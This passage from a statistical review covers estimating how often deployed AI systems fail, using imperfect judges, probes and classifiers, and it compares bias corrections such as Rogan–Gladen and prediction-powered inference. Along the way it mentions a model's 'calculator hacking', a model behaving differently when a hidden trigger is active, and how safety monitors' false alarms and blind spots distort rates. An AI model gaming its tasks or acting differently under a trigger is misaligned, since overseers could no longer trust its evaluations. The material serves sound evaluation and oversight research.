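*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, shows how bad this ratio can get. If 2% of citations were fabricated, two of the more aggressive models would catch at least 89% of the fabricated ones, but with a precision below 3%. They would flag about 30 times as many citations as were fabricated.

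The formula also means that a classifier can give the right count even if it is wrong about most of the cases it flags. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to sort security incidents into risk categories, and its precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. The count for a category with 13% precision is right only if the classifier also finds 13% of the true cases. With a recall of 90%, the count would be about seven times the true number.

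### Rates measured by judges and probes

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 model outputs that people had labelled as harmful or not. Its reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 45% of the outputs were harmful, and also determine each judge's false-positive rate. The last column of the table applies the same error rates to a system that gives a harmful output one time in a thousand.

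| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged rate when 45% are harmful | Flagged rate when 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.6% |

The HarmBench classifier comes closest to the truth when harm is common, because recall matters most there, and is furthest from it when harm is rare and false positives matter most. The two Qwen judges wrongly flagged only two or three outputs each, so their false-positive rates are very uncertain. Ordinary traffic might also produce fewer false positives than jailbreak attempts. But for any of these judges to come within 10% of a failure probability of 0.001, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.1%.

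Probes have the same difficulty. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests chosen to be on the same topics as harmful ones. According to the paper, these requests do not represent natural traffic, so the blocking rates of 13% to 26% are not estimates of φ in deployment. They do show how far φ can rise when harmless inputs resemble harmful ones.

Some published "false positive rates" are one minus precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged wrongly, rather than φ. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. It reports rates of this kind, 12% for high-confidence flags and 41% for medium-confidence flags. In the running case, one minus precision is 92%, while φ is 1%. The difference affects whether a rate can be reused on other data. Beauxis-Aussalet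 and Hardman show in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases* that a rate calculated among flagged cases changes when the proportion of truly positive cases in the data changes. Recall and φ need not change, because each is calculated within one true class.

Even an evaluator who only wants to compare two systems can't ignore the bias. The flagged rate changes by τ − φ for each unit change in θ. In the running case, doubling θ to 0.002 would raise the flagged rate by only 8%, slightly less than the rise if φ went from 1% to 1.1% because the new version had a different writing style.

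Fiedler measured τ − φ, which statisticians call Youden's J, for two judges marking answers to exam questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.52 on one model's maths answers, but only 0.09 on another model's biology answers. At 0.09, a change of ten percentage points in true accuracy would move the raw score by less than one point. The two models' true accuracies in maths differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

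Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made one of the largest recent attempts to estimate how often a model misbehaves. They used a model OpenAI had not yet released to generate new responses in real ChatGPT conversations, graded those responses with GPT-5, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those measured after release. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 responses and measured at 35.2.

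As in Angell and colleagues' experiments, the same judge scored both sides of the comparison, so if it missed half of all cases, both rates would halve and their ratio would stay the same. False alarms are easier to bound, because the flagged rate can't be lower than (1 − θ)φ. Sampling noise aside, the calculator-hacking grader's false-positive rate on the replayed conversations was therefore at most about 1.7 per 100,000, roughly 600 times lower than in the running case. This shows that a narrowly defined behaviour can be graded with very few false alarms. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replayed and real environments.

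Evaluators can often correct p if they know τ and φ. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, corrects for its judge's errors this way.

### Averaging scores instead of counting flags

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold then turns into a flag. Averaging the scores avoids choosing a threshold and gives the right answer if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the inputs with a score of 0.2 fail, and likewise for every other score. If the inputs are grouped by score, the average score is the sum over groups of each group's share of the inputs times its score. With calibration, each group's score equals its failure rate, so the sum is the overall failure rate θ.

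A classifier can be calibrated without being good at telling cases apart. In the running case, calibrated scores would be 0.083 for every flagged input and 0.0001 for every unflagged one, and they average to the true value of 0.001. If the unflagged inputs get a score of 0.001 instead, each of those scores is too high by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would be invisible on an ordinary calibration plot. But 99% of inputs are unflagged, so the average rises to 0.0019, nearly double the true value.

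Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues ran into this problem when they converted their classifier's scores into probabilities using verdicts logged by their language-model judge. Pooled over 1.66 million pairs of scores and verdicts, the probabilities added up to 1.01 times the number of positive verdicts, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The estimated counts added up to 2.26 times the true counts for criteria that matched fewer than 1% of the records, and 0.90 times for criteria that matched more than 20%.

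Increasing the sample from 500 to 1,000 records only reduced the median error from 29.5% to 29.3%. The researchers were testing their own company's product. They also used the judge's count as the "true" count, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy against human labels, but it is still a clear example of a bias floor.

### A logistic probe repeats the count

Suppose the evaluator trains a probe on a random sample of n verified labels. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives case i, with activations xᵢ, the score

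sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)), where zᵢ = a + w·xᵢ

The intercept a is the same for every case and w is a list of weights. Let yᵢ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Training without regularisation chooses a and w to maximise the log-likelihood:

Σ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Since the derivative of sᵢ with respect to zᵢ is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), the derivative of one term is

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) − (1 − yᵢ)sᵢ = yᵢ − sᵢ

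Raising a by a small amount raises every zᵢ by the same amount, so at the maximum

Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ) = 0

Dividing by n shows that the average score on the training cases equals the fraction of them that failed. The probe's average is therefore the same as the direct count, with the same relative error of about one over the square root of the number of failures. This holds for any activations, even ones unrelated to failure. It also holds if the evaluator penalises large weights, but not if the penalty includes the intercept.

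*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) makes a similar observation about calibrated classifiers in general. If the calibration sample is random, the expected estimate equals the fraction of positives in that sample, and the classifier only narrows the interval.

### What new unlabelled inputs add

The tighter interval comes from running the probe on inputs without labels. A direct count can be off because the sample happened to contain unusually many risky-looking inputs, or because unusually many inputs failed given how risky they looked. Let r be the true failure probability of an input given the probe's features. The variance of the count then splits into

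θ(1 − θ)/n = Var(r)/n + E[r(1 − r)]/n

Averaging the scores of N new inputs from the same distribution changes the Var(r)/n term to Var(r)/N. The other term, which only more labels can reduce, stays the same if the logistic model is right and n is large.

If the running case's flag is the only feature, r is 0.083 for flagged inputs and 0.0001 for the rest, so Var(r) is only 7% of the total variance. Ten million unlabelled inputs would improve the estimate about as much as 8% more verified labels. Unlabelled inputs would help more with a probe whose scores better separate failures from non-failures, because Var(r) would be larger.

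Evaluators can overlook the remaining error if somebody else trained the probe. Suppose a probe using this one feature was trained on 10,000 randomly sampled, labeled inputs, including about ten failures. Its average score would typically be off by 30% because of the particular failures in its training set. If an evaluator runs it on ten million inputs and considers only the spread of the scores, the standard error is about 0.3%. The 30% error was random when the probe was trained, but it is now fixed and biases every estimate made with that probe.

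### When the failure rate changes

A score that was calibrated at one failure rate is usually wrong at another. Suppose θ rises tenfold to 0.01, but failures and non-failures look the same as before, so τ and φ don't change. The classifier now flags 1.89% of inputs, and 48% of the flags are correct, so the old score of 0.083 for a flagged input is far too low. Averaging the old scores gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0017, only 66% higher than before.

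If the developers fix every failure, the classifier still flags 1% of inputs, and the average score is 0.00093. The evaluator would conclude that a system that never fails is almost as dangerous as before.

Probes are often trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures, which makes the error from averaging their outputs larger. In such a training set, a flag from the classifier in the running example would mean a 99% chance of failure, and no flag would mean a 9% chance. In deployment, these scores average about 0.10, which is a hundred times θ and a far worse estimate than counting flags gives.

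*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that averages of calibrated scores stay accurate when the mix of inputs changes, as long as each input's chance of failure stays the same. A new model version usually changes those chances, because the same request can be safe with one version and unsafe with another.

### Simple probes and flexible learners

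How fast the error falls as the number of training labels, n, grows depends on the kind of learner. If the true failure probability is a logistic function of the probe's features, the fitted weights have random errors of order n^(−1/2), and so does the average score. The score is a curved function of the weights, so errors above and below the true weights do not cancel exactly. This leaves a bias proportional to the square of the weight errors, which is of order 1/n. The bias shrinks faster than the random error, so for large n most of the error comes from variance.

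That result assumes many more failures than features. A probe on 4,000 activations, trained with 50 failures, can usually separate its training cases perfectly. The weights then grow without limit unless the evaluator uses regularisation, which introduces bias.

If the logistic shape is wrong, more training data will not correct the individual scores. But the intercept still moves the average score towards the correct failure rate for the distribution the training cases came from. The wrong shape can bias the average when the evaluator applies the probe to a different mix of inputs.

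A flexible learner can fit almost any shape, at the price of a slower rate. Take one that estimates the failure probability at each point by averaging the labels within a distance h. If the true probability varies smoothly over d features, this averaging causes a bias of order h². The neighbourhood contains about n·h^d labels, so the variance of each prediction is of order 1/(n·h^d). The prediction error is smallest when the squared bias and the variance are of similar size:

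h⁴ ≈ 1/(n·h^d), so h² ≈ n^(−2/(d + 4))

With one feature, the bias shrinks as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of labels, which is slower than the random error of a count. With ten features, it shrinks as n^(−1/7), so reducing it tenfold takes ten million times as many labels. Averaging over more unlabelled inputs does not reduce this bias, but an evaluator can remove much of it if further conditions hold.

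### Errors near the boundary of failure

Engineers describe more directly how a learned model's errors affect the failure probability. They often have a performance function g that is positive when a structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. Calculating g requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation, so they instead count how often a learned surrogate ĝ is zero or negative.

*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) splits the error of this count into two parts. Misclassified inputs make the surrogate's failure probability differ from the true one, and estimating the surrogate's failure probability from N samples adds a sampling error that falls as 1/√N. When N is large, the misclassification error dominates.

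The surrogate misclassifies an input only if its error is large enough to change the sign of g. A large error far inside the safe region is harmless, while a tiny one at the boundary can matter. The misclassification term therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. The margin condition limits this number by requiring that, for small t,

P(|g| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^κ

where P is the probability under the distribution that supplies the samples, and C and κ are positive constants. If κ = 1, halving the distance from the boundary halves the limit on the probability. A larger κ means fewer borderline cases.

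Let e be the surrogate's root mean squared error. Every misclassified input either lies within t of the boundary or has a surrogate error greater than t. The margin condition bounds the probability of the former by C·t^κ, and Markov's inequality bounds that of the latter by e²/t². Hence

P(misclassified) ≤ C·t^κ + e²/t²

Choosing t to minimise the right-hand side makes the bound proportional to e^(2κ/(κ + 2)). For κ = 1 this is e^(2/3), so even a surrogate whose error falls as n^(−1/2) is only guaranteed a misclassification rate that falls as n^(−1/3). The estimate may be more accurate than the bound suggests, because false alarms and missed failures can cancel and the bound ignores this. If the surrogate's error were at most e at every input, the bound would improve to C·e^κ.

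The bound limits the absolute error, so its constants matter a good deal when failures are rare. Even if only one input in a thousand lies near the boundary, those inputs are as numerous as all the failures in the running case. The bound also assumes that the simulation returns the value of g. A verified label for an AI system usually gives only the sign of g, and an all-or-nothing failure may have no natural distance from the boundary.

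Gao and Karniadakis tested where to run the computationally intensive simulations. They combined importance sampling with a surrogate and improved the surrogate in stages. From a pool of candidates, one version chose new training points near the estimated boundary and far from one another, while the other chose them at random. For three problems, the table gives the average of 50 runs and the share of the mean squared error that came from bias.

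| Problem | Reference probability | Estimate, chosen points | Share due to bias | Estimate, random points | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate failure modes | 1.21 × 10^−6 | 1.24 × 10^−6 | 18% | 0.76 × 10^−6 | 85% |
| Overheating, nonlinear model | 5.93 × 10^−5 | 5.86 × 10^−5 | 1% | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 98% |
| Heat conduction | 7.63 × 10^−5 | 7.57 × 10^−5 | 1% | 4.39 × 10^−5 | 94% |

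With random training points, the error came mainly from bias, and the estimates were roughly 40% to 60% too low. With similar numbers of simulations placed near the boundary, the error came mainly from variance. For the two heat problems, Gao and Karniadakis report a 19-fold reduction in the number of simulations compared with importance sampling using the real simulation, but they divide the initial 512 training simulations across all 50 runs. An engineer who needed only one estimate would run about 720 simulations instead of 220, and the reduction would be about sixfold.

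## Correcting a classifier with verified labels

Averaging a classifier's outputs leaves a bias that more unlabelled inputs cannot remove, but an evaluator can estimate it with verified labels. The evaluator labels a random sample of deployment inputs, compares the classifier's outputs with those labels, and uses the difference to correct the flagged rate on all the other inputs. Even a small sample removes the bias on average, but the correction has random error, so the estimate is variance-limited. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that it makes sense to combine human labels with a language-model judge's verdicts, because the labels alone give a noisy estimate and the verdicts alone give a biased one.

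But an unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. When failures are rare, some corrections need more labels than counting failures directly does, nearly always because of the classifier's false alarms.

### Subtracting the expected false alarms

Solving the formula for the flagged rate, p = θτ + (1 − θ)φ, for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

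θ̂ = (p̂ − φ̂)/(τ̂ − φ̂)

The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator corrects for missed failures. With the exact rates from the running case, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.001, the true failure probability.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate all three rates. Suppose p̂ comes from N unlabelled inputs, φ̂ from n₀ verified non-failures and τ̂ from n₁ verified failures. As before, J is τ − φ. Differentiating the formula shows that a small error δ in p̂ moves the estimate by δ/J. The same error in φ̂ moves it by −(1 − θ)δ/J, and in τ̂ by −θδ/J. The three errors are independent, so the variances add:

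Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²φ(1 − φ)/n₀ + θ²τ(1 − τ)/n₁]/J²

A relative standard error of 10% means a variance of 10^−8. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and a known recall, reducing the middle term to this level takes about 1.25 million verified non-failures, because the estimate depends on the small difference between 0.01089 and 0.01, and a slight error in φ is large compared with θ. Estimating recall takes far fewer labels, since 100 verified failures would contribute an error of only 3.4% of θ.

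With 1,000 verified non-failures, of which about ten are false alarms, the estimated failure probability has a standard error of 3.5 times θ and is negative about 42% of the time. The correction needs about 12,500 verified non-failures to have a lower mean squared error than always estimating zero.

A random sample with 1.25 million non-failures would also contain about 1,250 failures. Counting the failures directly gives a relative standard error of 2.8%, so an evaluator with that many labels would do better without the classifier.

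### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged rate without estimating recall or the false-positive rate. Let cᵢ be 1 if the classifier flags case i and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be its verified label. The estimate is the flagged rate on the unlabelled inputs minus the classifier's average error on the n labelled ones:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/n)·Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)

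The first term equals p on average and the second equals p − θ on average, so the estimate equals θ on average. This holds for any number of labels and any classifier, even one that flags inputs at random.

The difference cᵢ − yᵢ is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise. The variance of the estimate is therefore

p(1 − p)/N + [(1 − θ)φ + θ(1 − τ) − (p − θ)²]/n

In the running example, the term in square brackets is 0.00999, ten times the variance of a single failure label. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about one million labels, compared with 100,000 for direct counting. The correction needs more labels because it depends on how many false alarms happen to be in the labelled sample, and false alarms are ten times as common as failures here.

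If we ignore small terms, the method beats direct counting only if (1 − θ)φ + θ(1 − τ) is below θ. This requires false alarms to be rarer than correctly flagged failures, which means precision must be above one half. In the running case, precision is 8%.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a matching rule for spending a fixed budget on a cheap rater and an accurate one. If the cheap rater's mean squared error is larger than the variance of the accurate labels, the best policy is to label everything and ignore the cheap rater. Counting the cheap rater's own cost lowers this threshold slightly. In the running case, the classifier's mean squared error is 0.0101 and the variance of the labels is 0.001, so the best policy is to label everything. If φ were 0.0001 and a label cost 10,000 times as much as running the classifier, the best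 policy would be to label about one input in 200.

### Tuning the weight

A later version of prediction-powered inference multiplies the correction by a weight λ. Write ȳ for the share of labelled cases that failed and c̄ for the share of them that the classifier flagged:

θ̂ = ȳ − λ(c̄ − p̂)

If the labelled sample has a larger share of flagged inputs than the unlabelled data, it probably also contains too many failures, so the second term lowers the estimate. The flag is therefore a control variate, a quantity whose mean is known or easy to estimate and which helps cancel part of the sampling noise. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, because c̄ and p̂ have the same mean.

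Direct counting has λ = 0, and ordinary prediction-powered inference has λ = 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction also fits this formula if all its labels come from one random sample. In such a sample the flagged share is exactly

c̄ = φ̂ + (τ̂ − φ̂)ȳ

and using this to replace φ̂ in the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula turns it into

ȳ − (c̄ − p̂)/(τ̂ − φ̂)

so its weight is 1/(τ̂ − φ̂), or about 1.12 in the running case.

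The variance shows which weight is best. A case is both a failure and flagged with probability θτ, so the covariance of label and flag is

θτ − θp = θ(τ − p) = θ(1 − θ)J

With ample unlabelled inputs, the variance of the estimate is

[θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ(1 − θ)J + λ²p(1 − p)]/n

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ* = θ(1 − θ)J/(p(1 − p))

In the running case, λ* is 0.083. The variance is a parabola in the weight, symmetric about λ*, so the correction reduces variance only for weights between 0 and 0.165. Weights of 1 and 1.12 are both far too large. Chen and colleagues show that λ* equals the failure rate among flagged inputs minus the rate among unflagged ones. Flagged inputs here are 8.3 percentage points more likely to fail, but ordinary prediction-powered inference counts each flag as a whole failure. Calibrated scores would solve this problem if they replaced the flags,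 because a score of 0.083 already has the right size.

The table shows how many randomly chosen inputs need verified labels to reach a relative standard error of 10% when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. It covers the running case and a classifier with a hundredth of the false-positive rate.

| Method | Weight when φ = 0.01 | Labels when φ = 0.01 | Labels when φ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
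| Rogan–Gladen | 1.12 | 1,260,000 | 23,000 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.083 | 93,000 | 19,000 |

All of the corrections reduce the number of labels needed by at least three quarters with the better classifier, but only the tuned version reduces it with the original classifier, and only by 7%. The original classifier was more useful for choosing which inputs to label, since labelling flagged inputs at a higher rate and reweighting took about 17,000 labels.

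Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator using the same random labels and yes-or-no flags has a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference. Maximum likelihood, which fits θ, τ and φ together, has the same variance. Untuned prediction-powered inference has the next lowest, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest of the four unless the classifier is perfect.

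### Recall times precision

Iyanda and Arief work out how much variance a classifier can remove when the event is rare. Putting λ* into the variance formula leaves θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between label and flag:

ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ)/(p(1 − p))

Thus ρ² is the share of the variance that the correction removes. Let π be the precision. Since π = θτ/p, the ratio θ/p equals π/τ, and the formula becomes

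ρ² = τπ·(1 − φ/τ)²·(1 − θ)/(1 − p)

Suppose θ shrinks towards zero while the precision stays above some positive level. Then p = θτ/π also goes to zero, and so does φ/τ, which equals θ(1 − π)/(π(1 − θ)). Every factor except τπ tends to 1. The remaining share of the variance is therefore

1 − recall × precision

The better classifier in the table has recall and precision of about 0.9 each. It removes 81% of the variance, so it needs 19,000 labels instead of 100,000. Even perfect precision would leave 10% of the variance, because direct sampling would still be needed to find the failures the classifier misses.

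If the false-positive rate φ stays fixed while failures become rarer, the precision falls toward zero and the benefit disappears. With φ = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, the classifier removes 7% of the variance at θ = 0.001 and less than 0.1% at θ = 0.00001. To keep the benefit, φ must fall in proportion to θ. This is hard to achieve for catastrophic failures, where θ might be one in a million.

Even with a good classifier, the number of verified labels needed for a given relative error grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability θ. With recall and precision both at 0.9, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 19/θ labels, or 19 million for a one-in-a-million failure. The error still shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labels, although some control variates fitted by regression can improve on that rate under further conditions.

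Running the classifier on unlabelled inputs also takes resources, which limits their number, N. With n labels, the share of variance removed is ρ²·N/(n + N), so ten times as many unlabelled inputs as labels gives about a tenth less benefit than an unlimited number would. If one label takes as many resources as 10,000 classifier runs, Iyanda and Arief's formula for the best split gives about one label for every 28 inputs in the running case.

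### A ceiling set by the features

No classifier, however well trained, can remove more variance than its inputs allow. As before, let r be a case's true failure probability given its features, and let g be the classifier's score. Once those features are fixed, the remaining randomness in the label has nothing to do with g. The covariance of the label with g is therefore the same as the covariance of r with g, and the squared correlation of label and score factors into two parts:

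ρ² = [Cov(r, g)²/(Var(r)·Var(g))] × [Var(r)/(θ(1 − θ))]

The first factor is a squared correlation, so it is at most 1. The product therefore can't exceed the second factor, which does not depend on the classifier. A score reaches this limit when it is a straight-line function of r, so a score that is off by a constant or a scale factor does no harm as long as the weight is tuned.

A classifier that reads only the prompt can sometimes remove very little of the variance at most. Suppose an assistant's failures all come from one prompt in ten, and each of those prompts leads to a failure 1% of the time because of randomness in how the assistant generates its answer. Then θ is 0.001, and even a classifier that identified those prompts perfectly would remove only 0.9% of the variance. A classifier that also reads the answer can remove much more, because the answer usually determines whether the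 case is a failure.

Iyanda and Arief tested their formulas on a simulated electricity feeder. Each simulated day has a temperature, a load forecast and a storm flag that the classifier can read, plus noise that it cannot. An outage occurs when the load passes a limit, which they set so that they knew the outage probability exactly. The table gives the share of variance each control removed.

| Control | θ = 10^−3 | θ = 10^−6 |
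|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the load forecast alone | 0.1% | 0% |
| Threshold on temperature alone | 27% | 25% |
| Linear model | 40% | 40% |
| Boosted decision trees | 64% | 60% |
| Ceiling set by the features | 65% | 63% |

The load forecast had a correlation of 0.61 with the load but removed almost none of the sampling error. It tracks the load on moderate days but often misses the extreme days that cause outages. Iyanda and Arief prove that any proxy with a joint normal distribution with the load loses its effect as failures become rarer, unless the correlation is perfect. A score that ranks ordinary cases well may similarly be of little use for identifying catastrophic ones.

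The decision trees did well only because Iyanda and Arief trained them on 10,000 days drawn from a distribution tilted towards heat and high forecasts, which included hundreds of outages even at the lowest probability. The same trees trained on 10,000 ordinary days removed 34% of the variance at θ = 10^−3, 5% at 10^−4 and nothing below that. Training on unusual cases does not bias the estimate, provided the labels used for the correction are separate from the training data and come from the original distribution. An evaluator could therefore train a classifier on failures obtained through deliberate attacks and correct its estimate with labels from ordinary traffic.

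These simulations confirm the variance formulas, but an AI evaluator should expect smaller gains. The trees learned from the size of the load on each training day, while a verified label often records only whether the system failed. The simulator also used three features that Iyanda and Arief knew to be informative. When they doubled the noise hidden from the classifier, the ceiling fell from 64% to 38%.

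Estimating the weight also requires failures in the labelled sample. Using the same labels to estimate it adds a bias of order 1/n, which is negligible in large samples. But Iyanda and Arief found that with only about two observed outages, the fitted weight could increase the variance and the 95% intervals missed the true value too often. Coverage was close to 95% with about 20 or more outages. In the running case, observing 20 failures takes 20,000 labels. An evaluator with 1,000 labels would expect one failure and would do better to fix a small weight beforehand.

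### Judges no more accurate than the system

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a language-model judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction can cut the number of verified labels needed by more than half.

The variance formula explains why, at least for yes-or-no verdicts. The judge is wrong on a share (1 − θ)φ + θ(1 − τ) of cases, and the system fails on a share θ. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the system fails, then (1 − θ)φ ≥ θτ, so at least half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Precision is therefore at most 1/2, and so is recall times precision.

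The limit does not depend on failures being rare. For a judge that flags failures more often than non-failures, ρ² falls as the flagged rate p rises, so the best case has the lowest p allowed, which is 2θτ. Substituting this gives an expression that increases with τ, and at τ = 1 it equals

(1 − 2θ)/(2(1 − θ))

which is below 1/2 for every positive θ.

In the running example, the system succeeds 99.9% of the time and the classifier is right 99.0% of the time, so the limit applies. To avoid the limit, the classifier would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time, which is the accuracy of a classifier that never flags anything. The better classifier in the earlier table is right 99.98% of the time and reduces the number of labels needed about fivefold.

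In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical limit. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. But grading an answer can be much easier than producing it, for instance when the judge has a reference solution or can run the code. Such a judge may be more accurate than the model.

### Corrections tested on language-model judges

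Chen and colleagues tried the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used three pairings that included Claude Opus 4, with 414 to 494 votes each, and estimated how often people preferred Claude's answer. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as the verified labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

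| Correction | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.27–0.30 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that they were nearly useless, since a preference rate can only lie between 0 and 1. Intervals from the uncorrected verdicts were much narrower, but in several cases they never contained the true rate.

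This supports the theoretical ranking of the corrections, but it does not show that using the judges reduced the number of labels needed. Each split had only 41 to 49 labels, and even without a judge, the textbook formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide for that many labels. The judges were also weak. Their J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so by the variance formula they would remove only about 2% to 22% of the variance.

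If the judge's error rates are the same for several systems, an evaluator using Rogan–Gladen can measure them once and reuse them, which is a practical advantage over prediction-powered inference, where every system needs fresh labels. Fiedler tested this reuse and found it risky. An error in the reused rates biases the estimate, and dividing by J magnifies the bias. In one of his simulations, two models differed by five percentage points in true accuracy, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Correcting both with shared rates made the estimated difference more biased than the raw verdicts did, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

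The same thing happened with the biology questions. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, but 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Gemma 4, the other judge, had a similar gap. In one comparison with shared rates, the estimated difference was confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

Borrowing rates is even more dangerous when failures are rare. If a new version of the system in the running case has φ = 0.01 but the evaluator uses 0.011 from an old version, the estimated failure probability is −0.0001. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing rates, which uses some of the labels that sharing would have saved.

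### Known and partly known error rates

If the evaluator really does know τ and φ, unlabelled inputs become far more valuable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that the variance is then approximately

θ(1 − θ)/(n + ρ²N)

so each unlabelled input is worth ρ² of a verified label. In the running case ρ² is 0.073, and about 1.36 million unlabelled inputs could replace all 100,000 labels. With estimated rates, even infinitely many unlabelled inputs save only 7%.

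A mistake in the assumed rates brings back a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. Shen and colleagues find that a mistake in φ causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as a mistake of the same size in τ, which is 999 times as much in the running example.

They propose a compromise called constrained maximum likelihood, which fits θ, τ and φ together but keeps the judge's two rates within ranges that are plausible given the labelled data, usually 75% credible intervals. The constraint adds some bias but reduces variance, which is worthwhile when labels are few. Their theory also gives a sample size above which the unconstrained fit is better than a fit with the rates fixed at slightly wrong values.

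Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, where they estimated a classifier's error rate, and on unsafe answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned prediction-powered estimate and other corrections. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately raised the reduction to up to about 30%, mainly when few labels were available.

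The larger gain probably comes from using the judge's confidence, which a yes-or-no flag discards. The credible intervals are computed from the same labels as the rest of the fit, so they add no new information about the judge. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed values but not this double use of the labels.

### A sample bound for imperfect probes

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, also assumes known error rates. The work considers a model that behaves differently when a hidden internal trigger is active, and a probe that detects the trigger. The probe's quality γ is its recall minus its false-positive rate, the same quantity as J. Srivastava states that an evaluator can estimate the model's average loss in deployment to within ε, with probability at least 1 − η, using

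m ≥ (18/(γ²ε²))·ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from evaluation. Srivastava calls this rate "variance-limited" because m grows as 1/ε², and contrasts it with a "bias-limited" rate of 1/ε. That is the reverse of the usual relation, in which a bias-limited estimate needs more data for the same accuracy.

The bound leaves out the verified labels needed to learn the probe's error rates, so it can't be read as the number of verified labels required. It is also very loose for rare events. In the running case, it requires 12.5 billion samples to get within 10% of θ with 95% confidence, while the ordinary variance formula requires about 5.2 million unlabelled inputs if the error rates are known. Most of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as it did for direct counting.

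Srivastava's proof has a more serious problem in its second step, which corrects the average loss on triggered and untriggered inputs. This correction fails when triggers are rare, and the last line of the proof drops a factor equal to the trigger rate. The first step, which corrects the trigger rate as Rogan and Gladen do, is sound. The variance of the corrected rate is at most 1/(4mγ²), so halving the probe's quality γ quadruples the bound on the number of samples.

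In the running case, suppose every triggered input is a failure with a loss of 1 and every other input has a loss of 0. The average loss is then 0.083 among flagged inputs and 0.0001 among unflagged ones. From these averages, Srivastava's formula gives an estimated loss of 0.092 on triggered inputs, where the true value is 1, and −0.009 on untriggered ones, where it is 0. As the sample grows, the overall estimate converges to about −0.009 instead of 0.001, an error ten times the size of θ.

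## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

The corrections in the previous section all need verified failures. When failures are very rare, an evaluator with a few thousand labels will probably see none. The evaluator can instead measure something related that is common, fit a trend to it, and extrapolate to the rare failure.

The argument for extrapolating from common failures to rare ones is that developers have to decide whether to release a system anyway, and a rough estimate helps them more than a count of zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

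Extrapolation introduces a new source of bias. The data cover only the common cases, so the estimate for rare ones depends on an assumption about how the trend continues. If that assumption is wrong, more data of the same kind may not reduce the bias.

### Recombining activations

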